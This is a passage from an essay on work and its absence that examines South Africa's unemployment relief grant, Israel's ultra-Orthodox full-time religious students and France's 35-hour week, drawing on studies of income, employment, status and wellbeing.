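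Until 2020, no grant was for healthy working-age adults. *The labour market effects of cash transfers to the unemployed* (Bhorat and Köhler, 2024) attributes this gap to an assumption that they can support themselves by working. But many lived on their relatives' grants. A pensioner at a protest in October 2026 told GroundUp's *South Africa* (2026) that the old-age grant supported the whole family because "our kids are sitting at home and can't get jobs." Split among four people, that grant comes to R600 each, which is too little to buy enough food.

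### What R370 a month does

The Social Relief of Distress grant began in May 2020 as a temporary pandemic measure for unemployed adults with no other state support. It paid R350 a month, about 60% of the food poverty line at the time. The government has raised it only once, to R370 (just over US$20), which now covers 43% of the line.

Applicants must pass a bank check to get the grant, according to *Proposal for the extension, redesign, and repurposing of the SRD* (Orkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2024). Since April 2022 the grants agency has asked banks whether an applicant's monthly deposits exceed a ceiling. The ceiling was first R350, and the number of approved applicants fell from 11 million to about 4.2 million. The government then raised the ceiling to R624. The banks count every deposit as income, so R700 borrowed from a sister to buy food can disqualify someone who is still below the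 poverty line. A factsheet from the Institute for Economic Justice (IEJ, 2025), which campaigns for a basic income, cites estimates that 17 to 18 million people are poor enough to qualify for the grant, which about 8 million receive.

Orkin and colleagues use a model to estimate that 15.5 million people would live below the food poverty line without the grant, and that the grant reduces this number by at least 3.8 million, or about 24%. Most of the people the grant moves above the line were already fairly close to it. For someone with no other income, the R370 grant makes hunger less severe but doesn't end it.

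The grant also seems to help people look for work, at least at first. Bhorat and Köhler compared changes over time in people who started receiving it and in similar people who did not. Their later study with Ben Stanwix, which the three summarize in *Promises and limits* (Econ3x3, 2026), covers 2021 and 2022, when conditions were closer to normal.

| Effect of receiving the grant (percentage points) | 2020–2021 | 2021–2022 |
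| --- | --- | --- |
| Looking for a job | +4.4 | +3.4 |
| Trying to start a business | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| Having a job | +6.0 | +2.2 |

Bus fares and mobile data are expensive relative to a poor household's income, so some people can't afford to look for work until the grant arrives. But in both studies the effect on employment soon disappeared. In the later study, the grant raised employment by 2.6 percentage points in the first three months, but the effect was indistinguishable from zero by the third quarter. Losing the grant had a larger effect. It reduced job search by 7.1 points and employment by nearly 3, and the employment loss grew over time.

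People often apply for the grant just after their income collapses, and some would have found work anyway, so the grant may not have caused all of the early gain in employment. The later fading of that gain is easier to believe, because most unemployed South Africans are already looking for work and extra searching doesn't create vacancies. Americans who got $1,000 a month worked somewhat less, but R370 a month is too little for people to give up a job.

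In two recent papers, Lateef Bello and Dorah Dubihlela reached the opposite conclusion, that the grant cuts household income by 55% and makes people hungrier. Siyanda Baduza and Kelle Howson argue convincingly in Econ3x3's *Flawed methods lead to dangerous conclusions on SRD lifeline* (2026) that Bello and Dubihlela mistook the reason for getting the grant for its effect. The papers compared households before and after their grant status changed, but people qualify because their income has fallen.

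### Protest, murder and the riots of July 2021

Researchers at the University of Johannesburg estimated from police records that South Africa had about 11 protests a day between 1997 and 2013. Most were orderly, and nearly half were by workers over pay or conditions. Many of the others were about water, electricity and housing. People with jobs and a union therefore account for much of the unrest, which fits the pattern in Marienthal, where the unemployed mostly withdrew.

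Violent crime is a much bigger threat to most people than protest. South Africa's murder rate is over 40 per 100,000 people a year, among the highest in the world. Unemployment alone is a poor explanation. Unemployment stayed very high between 1994 and 2011, but the murder rate fell by more than half, then rose again after 2011. Spain had 26% unemployment in 2013 but fewer than one murder per 100,000 people. South Africa also has extreme inequality, many illegal guns, weak policing and a long history of political violence, which are at least as prominent as unemployment in most explanations of its crime.

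The worst unrest since 1994 came in July 2021, after former president Jacob Zuma went to prison for refusing to testify to a corruption inquiry. His supporters blocked roads in KwaZulu-Natal, his home province, and looting spread through its cities and on to Gauteng, the province around Johannesburg. More than 350 people died. An expert panel appointed by President Cyril Ramaphosa blamed infighting in the governing party, police failures and poverty made worse by the pandemic.

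Geography helps separate the effects of unemployment and politics. The Eastern Cape had the highest official unemployment of any province, at 47%, but stayed mostly calm. KwaZulu-Natal, where the looting began, had a rate slightly below the national average. Politics seems to have determined where and when the looting started, but joblessness probably helped it spread, since many people were in need and had little to lose.

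The relief grant had also lapsed at the end of April, about ten weeks before the riots. This may have added to the anger, but people in the calm provinces lost the money too. Ramaphosa announced the grant's return in late July, while shops were still clearing up. Like the Saudi king in 2011, he was offering money after unrest had alarmed the government, although the pandemic also gave him good reasons to restore the grant.

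### Fewer voters and a lost majority

The damage to democracy has been slower. Turnout among registered voters fell from 89% in 1999 to 59% in 2024. Because many adults had not registered, only about four in ten adults voted in 2024. In a 2021 survey by the research network Afrobarometer, about two-thirds of South Africans said they would give up elections if an unelected government could provide security, housing and jobs. Saying this in a survey is much easier than giving up the vote, but the responses suggest that many people's support for democracy depends on what it provides.

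The African National Congress (ANC), which had governed since the end of apartheid, fell from 57.5% of the vote in 2019 to 40.2% in 2024 and lost its majority for the first time. It accepted the result and formed a coalition that included its main rival, the Democratic Alliance.

High unemployment can't have been the only reason for the ANC's decline. Roughly a quarter of the workforce was unemployed in 2004, when the party won almost 70% of the vote. By 2024 voters had also lived through years of power cuts and an inquiry that documented large-scale corruption under Zuma. Zuma then backed a new party, which took 14.6% nationally and did best in KwaZulu-Natal, where the ANC's provincial vote fell from 54% to 17%. A split in the ruling party therefore accounts for much of the ANC's decline.

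Apartheid is harder to separate from unemployment because it shaped who is unemployed. It kept Black South Africans out of good schools and skilled jobs and moved many of them far from the cities. More than a third of Black workers are unemployed, compared with fewer than a tenth of white workers. Job losses from automation might not follow racial lines, and unemployment spread more evenly could cause less resentment. It could also produce a more powerful opposition if the people who lost their jobs were used to having political influence.

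South Africa is stable in one sense, since it has kept free elections, courts and a peaceful transfer of power through three decades of mass unemployment. Grants probably helped by preventing much worse poverty, but there is no similar country without grants to compare it with. It's also hard to call a country with this much murder and distrust a success.

### Does unemployment hurt less when it is common?

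As mentioned earlier, a British study found that unemployment does less harm when a partner, household or region is also short of work. This may be because people have less need to explain being out of work when those around them are too. The finding comes from the economist Andrew Clark's *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003), which used seven years of a survey that interviewed the same people every year and measured mental distress with a questionnaire. The effect was much stronger for men.

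Clark followed the same people over time, so the result doesn't simply reflect more resilient people living in high-unemployment regions. Clark also found that people whose wellbeing fell most after losing a job were less likely to still be unemployed later. So if widespread joblessness makes unemployment easier to bear, it may also make people less desperate to leave it. This is a problem for a region hoping to recover, but it matters much less if the jobs are gone for good.

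South Africa offers a tougher test because its unemployment was far higher than Britain's. Nattavudh Powdthavee's *Are There Geographical Variations in the Psychological Cost of Unemployment in South Africa?* (2007) used a 1993 national survey. Unemployment was associated with lower satisfaction, but the difference was smaller in areas with higher unemployment, much as Clark had found.

Geeta Kingdon and John Knight used the same survey to ask whether jobless South Africans had chosen not to work. They found that unemployment was linked to clearly lower satisfaction, even after allowing for income. People who had stopped looking for work were no happier than those still searching, which suggests they had given up rather than settled into a life they liked. The two findings are compatible. Unemployment may do less harm when many other people are also jobless, but it still did considerable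 harm in South Africa, where joblessness was already widespread.

The 1993 survey is weak evidence about individuals because one person reported satisfaction for the whole household. It also covers only one point in time, the last full year of white rule. A smaller satisfaction gap between workers and the unemployed could mean that the unemployed feel better, or that workers in depressed areas feel worse because they fear for their jobs and support more relatives. I think Clark's effect is real, but I wouldn't count on it to make mass automation painless.

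### A rightful share, or a job?

The anthropologist James Ferguson makes the best-known case for paying people who may never find work. *Give a Man a Fish* (2015) disputes the proverb that it is better to teach a man to fish. Industrial fleets already catch more than enough fish with very few workers, so another trained fisherman is likely to be unemployed. Ferguson argues that the man's main problem is having no claim to a share of the catch.

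Ferguson argues that citizens should have such a claim because they jointly own the country's wealth. That wealth includes minerals that nobody made, and it rests on the work and suffering of earlier generations, such as the Black miners who were underpaid under apartheid. He sees a grant as a rightful share of this wealth, like a shareholder's dividend, so citizens shouldn't have to prove need, look for work or feel grateful to receive it.

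This is an attractive answer to the problem of status, since an owner has a more respectable position than someone on relief. It would also suit an automated economy, where machines built on past human work produce most of the wealth. But most of the money for South African grants comes from taxes on current wages, profits and purchases, and the people paying those taxes may see that money as their own. Calling a payment a share also doesn't protect it, since Alaska's legislators have cut the state's dividend even though Alaskans regard it as their share of the oil.

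Many unemployed South Africans don't seem to think of grants this way. Decades of mass unemployment have not removed the norm that people should work. Hannah Dawson and Liz Fouksman interviewed people in poor settlements around Johannesburg for *Labour, Laziness and Distribution* (2020) and found that many of the unemployed believed income should come from work and worried that free money would make people lazy. At the protest in October 2026, a 26-year-old who had spent six years looking for permanent work and was barely surviving on the relief grant told GroundUp, "We want permanent jobs."

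But people may want jobs mainly for the money. At the minimum wage of R30.23 an hour, a 40-hour week pays about R5,200 a month, 14 times the relief grant. This choice doesn't show how many people would still want a job if the grant paid enough to live on. IEJ (2023) argues that a country doesn't have to choose between jobs and grants, because well-designed versions support each other. The job-search studies partly back this up, but they also show that a small grant can't make up for a lack of vacancies.

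### The basic income debate in 2026

In February 2026 the government said it would turn the relief grant into a permanent Livelihoods Support Grant, according to J-PAL's *Targeting South Africa's Social Relief of Distress Grant*. But the finance minister's October budget statement didn't mention this plan. It extended the existing grant by one year, to March 2028, and focused on stricter checks on who receives grants.

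Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that a separate policy called Basic Income Support is ready for cabinet. Officials designed it around the rules of the relief grant, so despite its name it is unlikely to be a basic income in the strict sense. Cabinet sent back an earlier draft in 2024 and asked for stronger links to employment. The Treasury now wants to wait for a court ruling and doubts that the country can afford a permanent program.

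In January 2025 the High Court found several of the relief grant's rules unconstitutional and ordered the government to accept applications in person and to raise both the payment and the income ceiling over time. The government appealed, and the appeal court heard the case in August 2026 but has not yet ruled. If the government loses, 3 to 13 million more people could qualify, and the Treasury estimates that the annual cost could rise from about R36 billion to R74 billion. South Africa's constitution includes a right to social assistance for people who can't support themselves. This gives recipients a constitutional basis for defending their income, which neither Alaskans nor the participants in Marienthal's job guarantee had.

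A real basic income would cost far more. GroundUp's *Social grants* describes a proposal to pay adults aged 18 to 59 R624 a month, which would cut the share of people below the food poverty line from about 25% to under 8%. It would cost R187 billion to R256 billion a year, depending on whether better-off people were excluded or taxed on it. Orkin and colleagues, who favor a larger relief grant, concluded that even a universal grant of R510 would need new taxes or more debt. In 2025 the government dropped a plan to raise value-added tax by half a percentage point after its coalition partners objected.

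## Ultra-Orthodox men in Israel: religious study in place of paid work

Unemployed South Africans get a little money from the state but no respected role. Many ultra-Orthodox men in Israel are also poor and have no paid job, but they spend their days studying the Talmud and other religious texts, often well into adulthood. Their community considers this at least as honorable as a job, so their lives are a test of whether people can have status without paid work.

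Israel has about 1.45 million ultra-Orthodox Jews, or Haredim, who make up 14% of its population. Single men study at a yeshiva and married men at a kollel, which pays them a small stipend. About 112,000 men were studying in kollels in 2023, up from 61,000 ten years earlier, according to the *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025* (Cahaner and Malach, Israel Democracy Institute, 2025).

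### Working wives and poor households

The men's employment figures below come from NEWSru.co.il's *Санкции против уклонистов привели к росту занятости мужчин-ультраортодоксов* (2026) ("Sanctions on draft evaders raised employment among ultra-Orthodox men"). The other figures come from Cahaner and Malach.

| | Haredim | Other Jews in Israel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men with a job, third quarter of 2026 | 57% | 86% |
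| Women with a job, 2025 | 81% | About 82% |
| Average gross household income per month, 2022 | 14,816 shekels | 24,466 shekels |
| Families in poverty, 2023 | 33% | 14% |
| Households short of food, 2024 | 25% | 19% |
| People who volunteer | 40% | 23% |
| Adults who give to charity | 89% | 61% |

More than half of Haredi men have jobs, contrary to the stereotype that none of them work. Their 57% employment rate is a record, though a statistical method introduced in 2025 added between 1 and 1.6 percentage points.

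*Subsidized Sacrifice* (Berman, 1999) reports that in 1995, families with a father aged 25 to 54 in full-time study had about 42% of the income of an average two-parent family. Stipends and other payments from institutions made up 39% of these families' income, and child allowances 32%. Only 18% came from earnings, nearly all of them the wife's. Wives now contribute much more, because the share of Haredi women with a job has risen from about half to four-fifths since 2003. Many families also get subsidized daycare and discounts on local taxes.

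Charity covers some of what Haredi families can't afford. Neighbors run free-loan funds, and some shops sell food cheaply or give it away. Poverty is more than twice as common among Haredim as among other Jews, but food shortages are only about a third more common, possibly because of this help. But people can only help each other so much when most of them are poor. Only 41% of Haredim think they could cover an unexpected expense without help from family, compared with 63% of other Jews.

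### What the study hall supplies

A kollel offers all five of Jahoda's latent functions, the non-financial goods that people usually get from a job.

- Time structure. The day has set study sessions and prayer times, and the year has terms and breaks.
- Social contact. Men usually study in pairs, reading a passage aloud and arguing over what it means. Someone who stays in bed leaves his partner with nobody to argue with.
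- Collective purpose. Haredim believe that God commands study and that it protects the whole Jewish people. *Torah is their Trade* (2003) describes an ideal of spending every waking hour in study and prayer.
- Status. A gifted scholar is a sought-after husband. Israelis also have a phrase for full-time students, "Torah is his trade", which turns study into an occupation.
- Activity. There is always another page to prepare for tomorrow's session.

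Haredi men probably benefit from having a respectable name for their situation, as did unemployed Germans who reached retirement age. But retirees have normally worked for decades, while a Haredi man can be a full-time scholar at 25 without ever having held a job. Of these cases, this one comes closest to offering a respected role to young adults whose labor isn't needed.

BloombergQuint's *In a Post-Work World, Israel's Ultra-Orthodox Point the Way* cites a government survey in which 98% of Haredim said they were satisfied with their lives, a higher share than in any other group in Israel. This figure covers women and working men as well as students, so it can't show that full-time study makes men happy. A better test would compare Haredi men who study with similar Haredi men who have jobs, since religion, large families and close neighbors could make both groups content. Only about a quarter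 of Haredim are satisfied with their economic situation, roughly the same share as among other Jews.

### Why study until 40?

In the 1990s, Haredi men in Israel studied full time until age 40 on average. The economist Eli Berman found this hard to explain, because a 35-year-old student could have earned more than twice his stipend by taking a job. Avoiding the army was one reason to keep studying, but 46% of Haredi men aged 41 to 45 were still studying after they had become exempt for life. Love of learning wasn't a full explanation either, because Haredi men abroad rarely studied full time past 25. In Montreal's Hasidic community, only 6% of men aged 25 or older studied full time.

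Berman (2000), in *Sect, Subsidy, and Sacrifice*, proposed that long study proves a man's commitment to the community. The argument has four steps.

1. Haredim insure one another. They lend money without interest, visit the sick, and help each other find jobs and spouses.
2. Such generosity attracts people who would take the help but give little back, or leave later.
3. Nobody can observe devotion directly, so the community looks for a sacrifice that only devoted people would make. Years of study without a proper income fit well, because they cost most to a man who wants money and a secular life.
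4. Stipends and draft exemptions make study less of a sacrifice. A few years now prove little, so committed men have to study longer to stand out.

A made-up example shows how a subsidy can lengthen study. Suppose membership in the community is worth 300,000 shekels over a lifetime, and each year of study costs an uncommitted man 50,000 shekels in lost pay. The community can keep him out by expecting more than six years of study. If the state then pays students 20,000 shekels a year, study costs him only 30,000 a year, and the community has to expect more than ten years to keep him out. The subsidy was meant to help poor families, but much of it pays for four more years of study without a wage.

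Berman's best evidence comes from Shas, a party that Haredim of mainly Middle Eastern and North African origin founded in 1984. It quickly won state money for its own schools and yeshivas. Between the early 1980s and the mid-1990s, the share of men aged 25 to 54 in full-time study rose from 38% to 54% among these Haredim, and from 47% to 54% among Haredim of European origin, whose institutions already had funding.

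This is good evidence that subsidies increase study, but the reason could be simpler than Berman's. Paying men to study on condition that they don't work would keep some of them out of jobs even if nobody needed to prove their commitment to the community. Poor job prospects also mattered, since an extra year of secular schooling raised pay by about 9% and an extra year of yeshiva by about 2%.

Another problem, raised by the economist Yoram Weiss, is that neighbors should know a man well by the time he is 40. Berman replied that students see themselves as untested until they leave the study hall, and that a father of that age will soon need the community's help to buy apartments for his children when they marry. Both replies are plausible, but I think the effect of subsidies is much better established than the signaling explanation for it.

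Berman recommended that the state support poor Haredi families through programs that don't depend on religion or study, such as child allowances and job training for anyone who needs them. A basic income would also meet this condition.

### What happened when the state cut allowances

Israel's child allowances used to rise steeply from the third child on, which favored Haredi and Arab families. In 2003 a government without Haredi parties cut the allowances sharply, especially for children born in or after June that year. In 2004 a mother of four received 1,048 shekels a month if her youngest was born in May 2003, but 616 if that child was born in June.

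The share of Haredi men with a job rose from 37% in 2003 to 52% in 2015, but it had reached only about 40% by 2009. That timing is a poor fit for the common view that the cuts caused the rise. The government was also cutting other benefits, and a 2002 law had given Haredi men a way to train for work and then do a shorter form of service. The Jerusalem Post gives a rate of 43% for men in 2003, but that appears to be the figure for men and women together, which INSS (2021) also reports.

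Two studies tried to isolate the effect of the allowances. *The Effect of Child Allowances on Labor Supply* (Mazar and Reingewertz, 2018) compared fathers of four or five children, who lost the most from the cuts, with fathers of two or three. The share working or looking for work rose by 2.8 percentage points more among fathers with larger families. But the study covers all Israelis, not just Haredim, and the two groups were already following different trends before the cuts. The version published in 2023 reports results only for women.

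*Adjustments to Reduced Cash Transfers* (Gershoni, Gihleb and colleagues, 2025) compared families whose fourth or later child was born just before or just after the June 2003 cutoff. Families who missed the cutoff lost about $9,200 over more than ten years. Arab fathers eventually worked more, and Arab families had about 10% fewer children. Jewish parents did not work more or have fewer children, but they became about 4% more likely to send their school-age children to ultra-Orthodox schools, which offered free lunches and longer days but taught fewer secular subjects. Boys in these families were later 4.6 percentage points less likely to go on to postsecondary education.

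This result also covers Jewish families in general. It fits Berman's idea that religious communities work as insurance and suggests that cutting benefits can push people toward a community that discourages paid work. It can't show how Haredi men responded to the cuts as a whole, because families on both sides of the cutoff lost some money.

Men's employment stalled for about a decade after 2015. Cahaner and Malach think more generous state support for students was a likely cause. Draft policy may also have contributed. The Haredi Institute for Public Affairs partly blames the stall on efforts to conscript Haredi men who had left yeshiva and were officially employed, according to Ynet's *One in eight Israelis is Haredi; decline in birth rates continues*. These efforts gave men a reason to keep studying or to work off the books.

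Employment then rose from 52.8% in the third quarter of 2025 to 57% a year later. NEWSru.co.il links the rise to new financial sanctions on men who don't report for military service. Some of those men may have started working because they needed the money, while others may already have had jobs and no longer had a reason to hide them.

### Who serves and who pays

In Israel's early years, the government exempted about 400 yeshiva students from the army so that they could rebuild a tradition of scholarship that the Holocaust had nearly destroyed. It removed the limit on exemptions in 1977, when Haredi parties began to hold the balance of power. The number of exempt men then grew with the Haredi population, while most other Jewish men still had to serve.

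The war that followed the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, made this much harder for other Israelis to accept. Reservists spent months away from their families and jobs, but only about 2,560 Haredi men enlisted in 2024. On June 25, 2024, nine High Court judges ruled unanimously that the government had no legal basis for a blanket exemption. The government had to draft yeshiva students and could no longer fund yeshivas for students who avoided service without a legal exemption.

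Haredi leaders argue that full-time students defend the country spiritually. They also fear that the army would draw young men away from religion. Cahaner and Malach report that most soldiers the state counts as Haredi no longer see themselves that way. This gives some support to the leaders' fear, though some of these soldiers may have left the community before enlisting.

The cost to the state is also disputed. In June 2026 the Finance Ministry estimated that each Haredi household leaves the state with a deficit of 10,500 shekels a month, according to Globes' *Treasury* (2026). Haredi households pay about a third as much in income tax, social security and health insurance as other households. The economist Dan Ben-David warned in Prospect's *An Orthodox challenge* that "we could lose the country" if Haredi schooling and employment didn't change.

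The state has withdrawn daycare subsidies from families whose father avoids the draft. The Yeshiva World's *Unprecedented Injustice* (2026) reports that Haredi women threatened to go to court and asked for at least an exemption for working families. Their objection is reasonable, because a mother who loses affordable daycare may have to give up the job that supports her family.

In July 2026 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed a law that froze arrests of yeshiva students who ignored their military call-up. The Supreme Court struck it down in September. Eight of the nine judges found that the law seriously violated the right to equality (Baruch, 2026, *Supreme Court unanimously strikes down law freezing arrests of haredi draft evaders*).

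An election that fall left Gadi Eisenkot, a former army chief, trying to form a government. He had called the draft the only issue on which he wouldn't compromise, according to Israel National News' *United Torah Judaism demands draft exemption without targets or sanctions* (2026). By December 3 he was close to a deal with United Torah Judaism, a Haredi party. i24NEWS's *Eisenkot agrees with UTJ on Torah study law, 50% Haredi draft target* (2026) lists the reported terms:

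- a basic law exempting Torah students from the draft
- conscription of half of each year's Haredi men within a few years
- an immediate freeze on arrests
- a retroactive exemption for Haredi men aged 26 and over

Eisenkot's legal adviser called the arrangement absurd, and several of his party's legislators objected to it, according to The Yeshiva World's *INTERNAL REVOLT* (2026). The talks were still going on in early December.

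Haredi parties won 14% of the vote in 2022, enough to decide who governs when the other parties are evenly split. Full-time study has therefore lasted for decades even though most other Israelis don't accept it as fair.

### A model for life after work?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has called Haredi men "the most successful experiment so far" in living contentedly without work. In an essay republished by Carierista as *The meaning of life in a world without work*, he argues that people can find deep meaning in activities with no economic purpose, from religious ritual to football, as long as somebody covers their basic needs. The JC's *What Charedim can teach us in a world of robots* also argues that devotion to study could be a model for an age of automation.

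Many Haredim would object to the comparison with football. They study because they believe God requires it, not to fill their time, and studying might no longer give their lives meaning if they saw it as a pastime. A government that pays people to study can't make their neighbors believe that the study matters.

The high satisfaction scores may also overstate how satisfied Haredi men are. A man who believes God wants him to live this way may be reluctant to tell an interviewer that he is unhappy. Unhappy people who left the community no longer count as Haredi, which raises the average score.

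Leaving the Haredi community is hard. Only 16% of Haredi boys take any of the exams that lead to a high school diploma, compared with 86% in the state and state-religious schools. A man who leaves at 25 has few qualifications and may lose his family's support and the community's loans and other help, so some men who seem content to study may have no good alternative.

Harari acknowledges that the wives often work, but this is a bigger problem for his argument than he suggests. Haredi women, who have six or seven children on average, are as likely to have a job as other Jewish women. Most of the men who study still depend on paid work, but their wives do it. If AI took the women's jobs too, the families would lose their main earnings, and nobody knows whether the women would gain a role as respected as the men's.

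Working taxpayers cover much of the remaining cost, and the Haredi population is growing by about 4% a year, fast enough to double in 17 years. Harari could answer that in an automated economy, the wealth produced by machines would cover this cost. That might end the argument over money, but many Israelis are angry mainly because their own children have to risk their lives in the army while yeshiva students don't.

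## Shorter hours in France and the value of shared free time

In many Haredi families the wife has a job and the husband doesn't. In the other cases, too, some people work full time and others not at all. Work can also decline by everyone doing less of it. In 1870 a full-time worker in France or the United States worked roughly 3,000 hours a year. The average French worker now works about half that, and this long decline did not produce mass unemployment.

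### Why Americans work more than Europeans

The table uses rounded OECD figures for 2023. They count everyone with a job, so Germany's many part-timers pull its average down.

| Country | Average hours per worker per year | Difference from the US |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea | 1,870 | +4% |
| United States | 1,800 | |
| Japan | 1,610 | −11% |
| France | 1,500 | −17% |
| Germany | 1,340 | −26% |

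The gap in working hours between Europe and America is fairly new. *Work and Leisure in the U.S. and Europe* (Alesina, Glaeser and Sacerdote, 2005) reports that hours per person were about the same in the early 1970s. By the early 2000s, people of working age, including those without jobs, averaged 25.1 hours a week in the United States, 18.7 in Germany and 18.0 in France.

- Taxes. The economist Edward Prescott argued that higher European taxes account for virtually the whole gap, because they reduce what a worker keeps from an extra hour. But people would have to respond to taxes far more strongly than most studies find, especially men. The link between taxes and hours also disappears in comparisons that take account of unions or labor regulation.
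- Unions and law. As European industries declined in the 1970s and 1980s, unions demanded shorter hours under slogans such as "work less, work all". Governments also required long paid holidays. In an accounting sense, legally required holidays explain 80% of the gap in weeks worked per year and 30% of the gap in total hours.
- Culture. Europeans may simply value leisure more. But before the First World War, Americans worked fewer hours than the French or the Germans, so the two cultures would have had to swap places.

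Alesina and colleagues favor unions and law as the explanation for shorter hours, and I think they are mostly right. Still, voters who want long holidays tend to elect governments that require them, so law and culture are hard to separate. The explanations can also reinforce each other. If people enjoy a vacation more when friends and family are off too, a law that gives some people more time off makes others want it as well, which Alesina and colleagues call a social multiplier. They also find that people are a bit happier where the law requires more vacation, though they warn that this is far from a policy recommendation.

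### France's 35-hour week

France has tried several times to fight unemployment by shortening the week. *Working time regulation in France from 1996 to 2012* traces the idea to the left-wing government of 1936, which introduced a 40-hour week and two weeks of paid vacation. In 1981, another left-wing government planned to reach 35 hours by 1985, but stopped at 39. A third took office in 1997, when unemployment was high, and cut the week to 35 hours. Its reform had four main parts.

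1. The standard full-time week fell from 39 hours to 35, in 2000 for firms with at least 20 workers and in 2002 for smaller ones.
2. Monthly pay stayed the same, which made each hour 11.4% more expensive.
3. Employers had to pay 25% extra for work beyond 35 hours. Managers mostly got additional days off.
4. Firms that signed an agreement to cut hours paid lower payroll taxes on their low-wage workers.

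France's 35-hour week is the threshold for overtime, not a maximum. Later governments made overtime easier, and full-time workers averaged 37.3 hours a week in 2019, according to The Connexion's *Former French minister calls for end to 35-hour week*.

The government hoped that firms would hire people to cover the missing hours. A workshop with 35 employees working 39 hours a week gets 1,365 hours of work, and with a 35-hour week it would need 39 employees for the same total. This assumes that the employer still wants 1,365 hours of work when each hour costs more.

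*The Effects of a Shorter Workweek on Employment, Output, and Productivity* (Carry, Montialoux and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence. It compares firms that had 22 to 48 employees in 1997 with firms that had 10 to 18 and did not yet have to comply with the shorter workweek. It also estimates what would have happened without the tax cuts, using differences between firms in how many full-time staff they had to put on shorter hours and how many low-wage staff qualified for the tax cut.

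| Effect by 2001 | Actual reform | Without the tax cuts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of jobs | No change | −4% |
| Total hours worked | −6% | −9.5% |
| Output (value added) | −1% | −1.6% |

Only about a third of the larger firms switched to 35 hours because of the mandate. In those firms, the effects on hours and output were therefore about three times the average across all the larger firms, but the number of jobs still did not change.

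Output fell much less than hours because people produced more per hour. Carry and colleagues estimate this gain at about 2%, after allowing for firms' shift toward more skilled staff. In that shift, less-skilled workers lost jobs while the number of managers and professionals grew. Each job saved by the tax cuts cost the state 63% of a year's gross wage.

An earlier comparison of large and small firms by Estevão and Sá (2008) also found no change in total employment, but it found more turnover, as firms let go of workers who had become more expensive. French officials had credited the reform with creating about 350,000 jobs. If those jobs existed, the work of Carry and colleagues suggests that the tax cuts created them. *The Effects of reducing working hours on Employment* compares the government's forecasts with later evaluations and finds that the working week shrank less than officials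 had expected.

The 35-hour week gave people with jobs more free time but didn't share work with the unemployed. The result might be different if machines had already removed the work, because firms would then be choosing between shorter hours and layoffs, not trying to replace hours they still needed. Someone would still have to pay to keep wages from falling along with hours. In 2025 Spain's parliament blocked a proposal for a shorter week that offered employers nothing to offset the cost, although Mexico adopted a shorter week without such help in 2026.

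### Were people happier?

*The shorter workweek and worker wellbeing* (Lepinteur, 2016) followed the same workers before and after the French reform and an earlier Portuguese one, which cut the week from 44 hours to 40 in two steps. Compared with workers whose standard hours stayed the same, those affected worked 1.7 fewer hours a week in Portugal and 1.1 fewer in France, with no loss of monthly pay.

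Satisfaction with leisure rose by 0.13 standard deviations in Portugal and 0.15 in France, and job satisfaction rose by 0.07 and 0.09 respectively. These gains are small, but the cut in hours was small too. The survey didn't measure satisfaction with life as a whole. Estevão and Sá found signs that French women gained from the shorter week but men did not, and that managers were worse off.

Japan and South Korea shortened the working week by making employers pay overtime rates after fewer hours. *Does labor legislation benefit workers?* (Hamermesh, Kawaguchi and Lee, 2017) found that life satisfaction rose more among the workers most likely to be affected. But a study of the Korean reform by Robert Rudolf, cited by Lepinteur, found no significant effect on satisfaction with either work or life. Rudolf attributes this to people having to fit the same work into less time, which would also help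 explain why French firms lost so little output.

Companies have since tried bigger cuts. The largest study, *Work time reduction via a 4-day workweek finds improvements in workers' well-being* (Fan, Schor and colleagues, 2025), covers 2,896 employees at 141 organizations in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each organization first reorganized its work to save time, then tried a four-day week at full pay for six months. Burnout fell, and job satisfaction, mental health and physical health improved. Staff at 12 companies that kept their normal hours showed no such pattern, and the gains were largest among employees whose own hours fell the most.

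The organizations weren't chosen at random for the four-day week. Their managers volunteered, probably because they expected it to work, and employees who like having Fridays off have a reason to rate the trial favorably. A government-funded trial in Portugal, with 41 companies and about 1,000 employees, also reported fewer mental health problems, according to Personnel Today, but had the same weakness. ETUI (2026), the research institute of Europe's trade unions, calls the evidence from such pilots "robust". I'd call it encouraging, because the results agree with the more modest gains from national laws, which employers couldn't opt out of.

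### When other people are free

Young and Lim (2014), in *Time as a Network Good*, used surveys of more than half a million Americans and found that mood improved at weekends for workers and the unemployed alike, even though the unemployed have every day off. According to ScienceBlog's *Weekend happiness, unemployment blues*, the unemployed got about 75% of the lift that workers got.

People seem to feel better at weekends because they have more company. Workers spent about three and a half hours a day with family during the week and almost seven at weekends, and the pattern for the unemployed was similar. People who spent the weekend alone felt only slightly better. Young and Lim conclude that free time is a "network good", which, like a telephone, is more useful when more people have it. An unemployed person gets less from a free Tuesday than from a Saturday because most other people are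 at work or school.

Other studies find a weaker effect. Helliwell and Wang's *Weekends and Subjective Well-Being* also used the American poll and found the weekend lift to be twice as large for full-time workers as for everyone else. Hoang and Knabe's *Time Use, Unemployment, and Well-Being* (2020) analyzed British time diaries and found that workers clearly enjoyed weekends more than weekdays, while the unemployed enjoyed both about equally. That study included only 123 unemployed people, too few to rule out a lift as large as the one Young and Lim found. Getting away from work is clearly part of what makes weekends pleasant, and the American data suggest that company is another large part.

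In *Vacation, Collective Restoration, and Mental Health in a Population*, Hartig, Catalano and colleagues (2013) examined 147 months of antidepressant sales by Swedish pharmacies. In months when more workers were on vacation than expected for the season (by about 38,000 on average), pharmacies dispensed about 1% less antidepressant medication. The drop was about as large among people over 64, most of whom had no job. Hartig and colleagues think older people benefited because their children and friends had time for them.

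The effect was small and did not carry over to the next month. Doctors also take vacations, which could mean fewer prescriptions. Hartig and colleagues reply that the health service planned for staff absences, and they found no sign of patients stocking up beforehand. This explanation is therefore less likely, but still possible.

### Free time that people didn't choose

The British diaries also show what people do when a job no longer fills the day. The table gives average minutes per day, including weekends.

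| Activity | Employed | Unemployed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working and commuting | 305 | 0 |
| Sleeping | 496 | 542 |
| Watching TV and video | 117 | 194 |
| Playing games | 10 | 33 |
| Looking for work | 1 | 32 |
| Studying and training | 3 | 13 |
| Volunteering and community activities | 6 | 15 |
| Social life | 44 | 43 |

The unemployed had about five more hours a day to fill. They spent two of those hours on television and sleep, and none on socializing. A related paper, *Social Contacts, Unemployment, and Experienced Well-Being* (2022), found that unemployed Britons were more often alone and only partly replaced the company they had lost at work.

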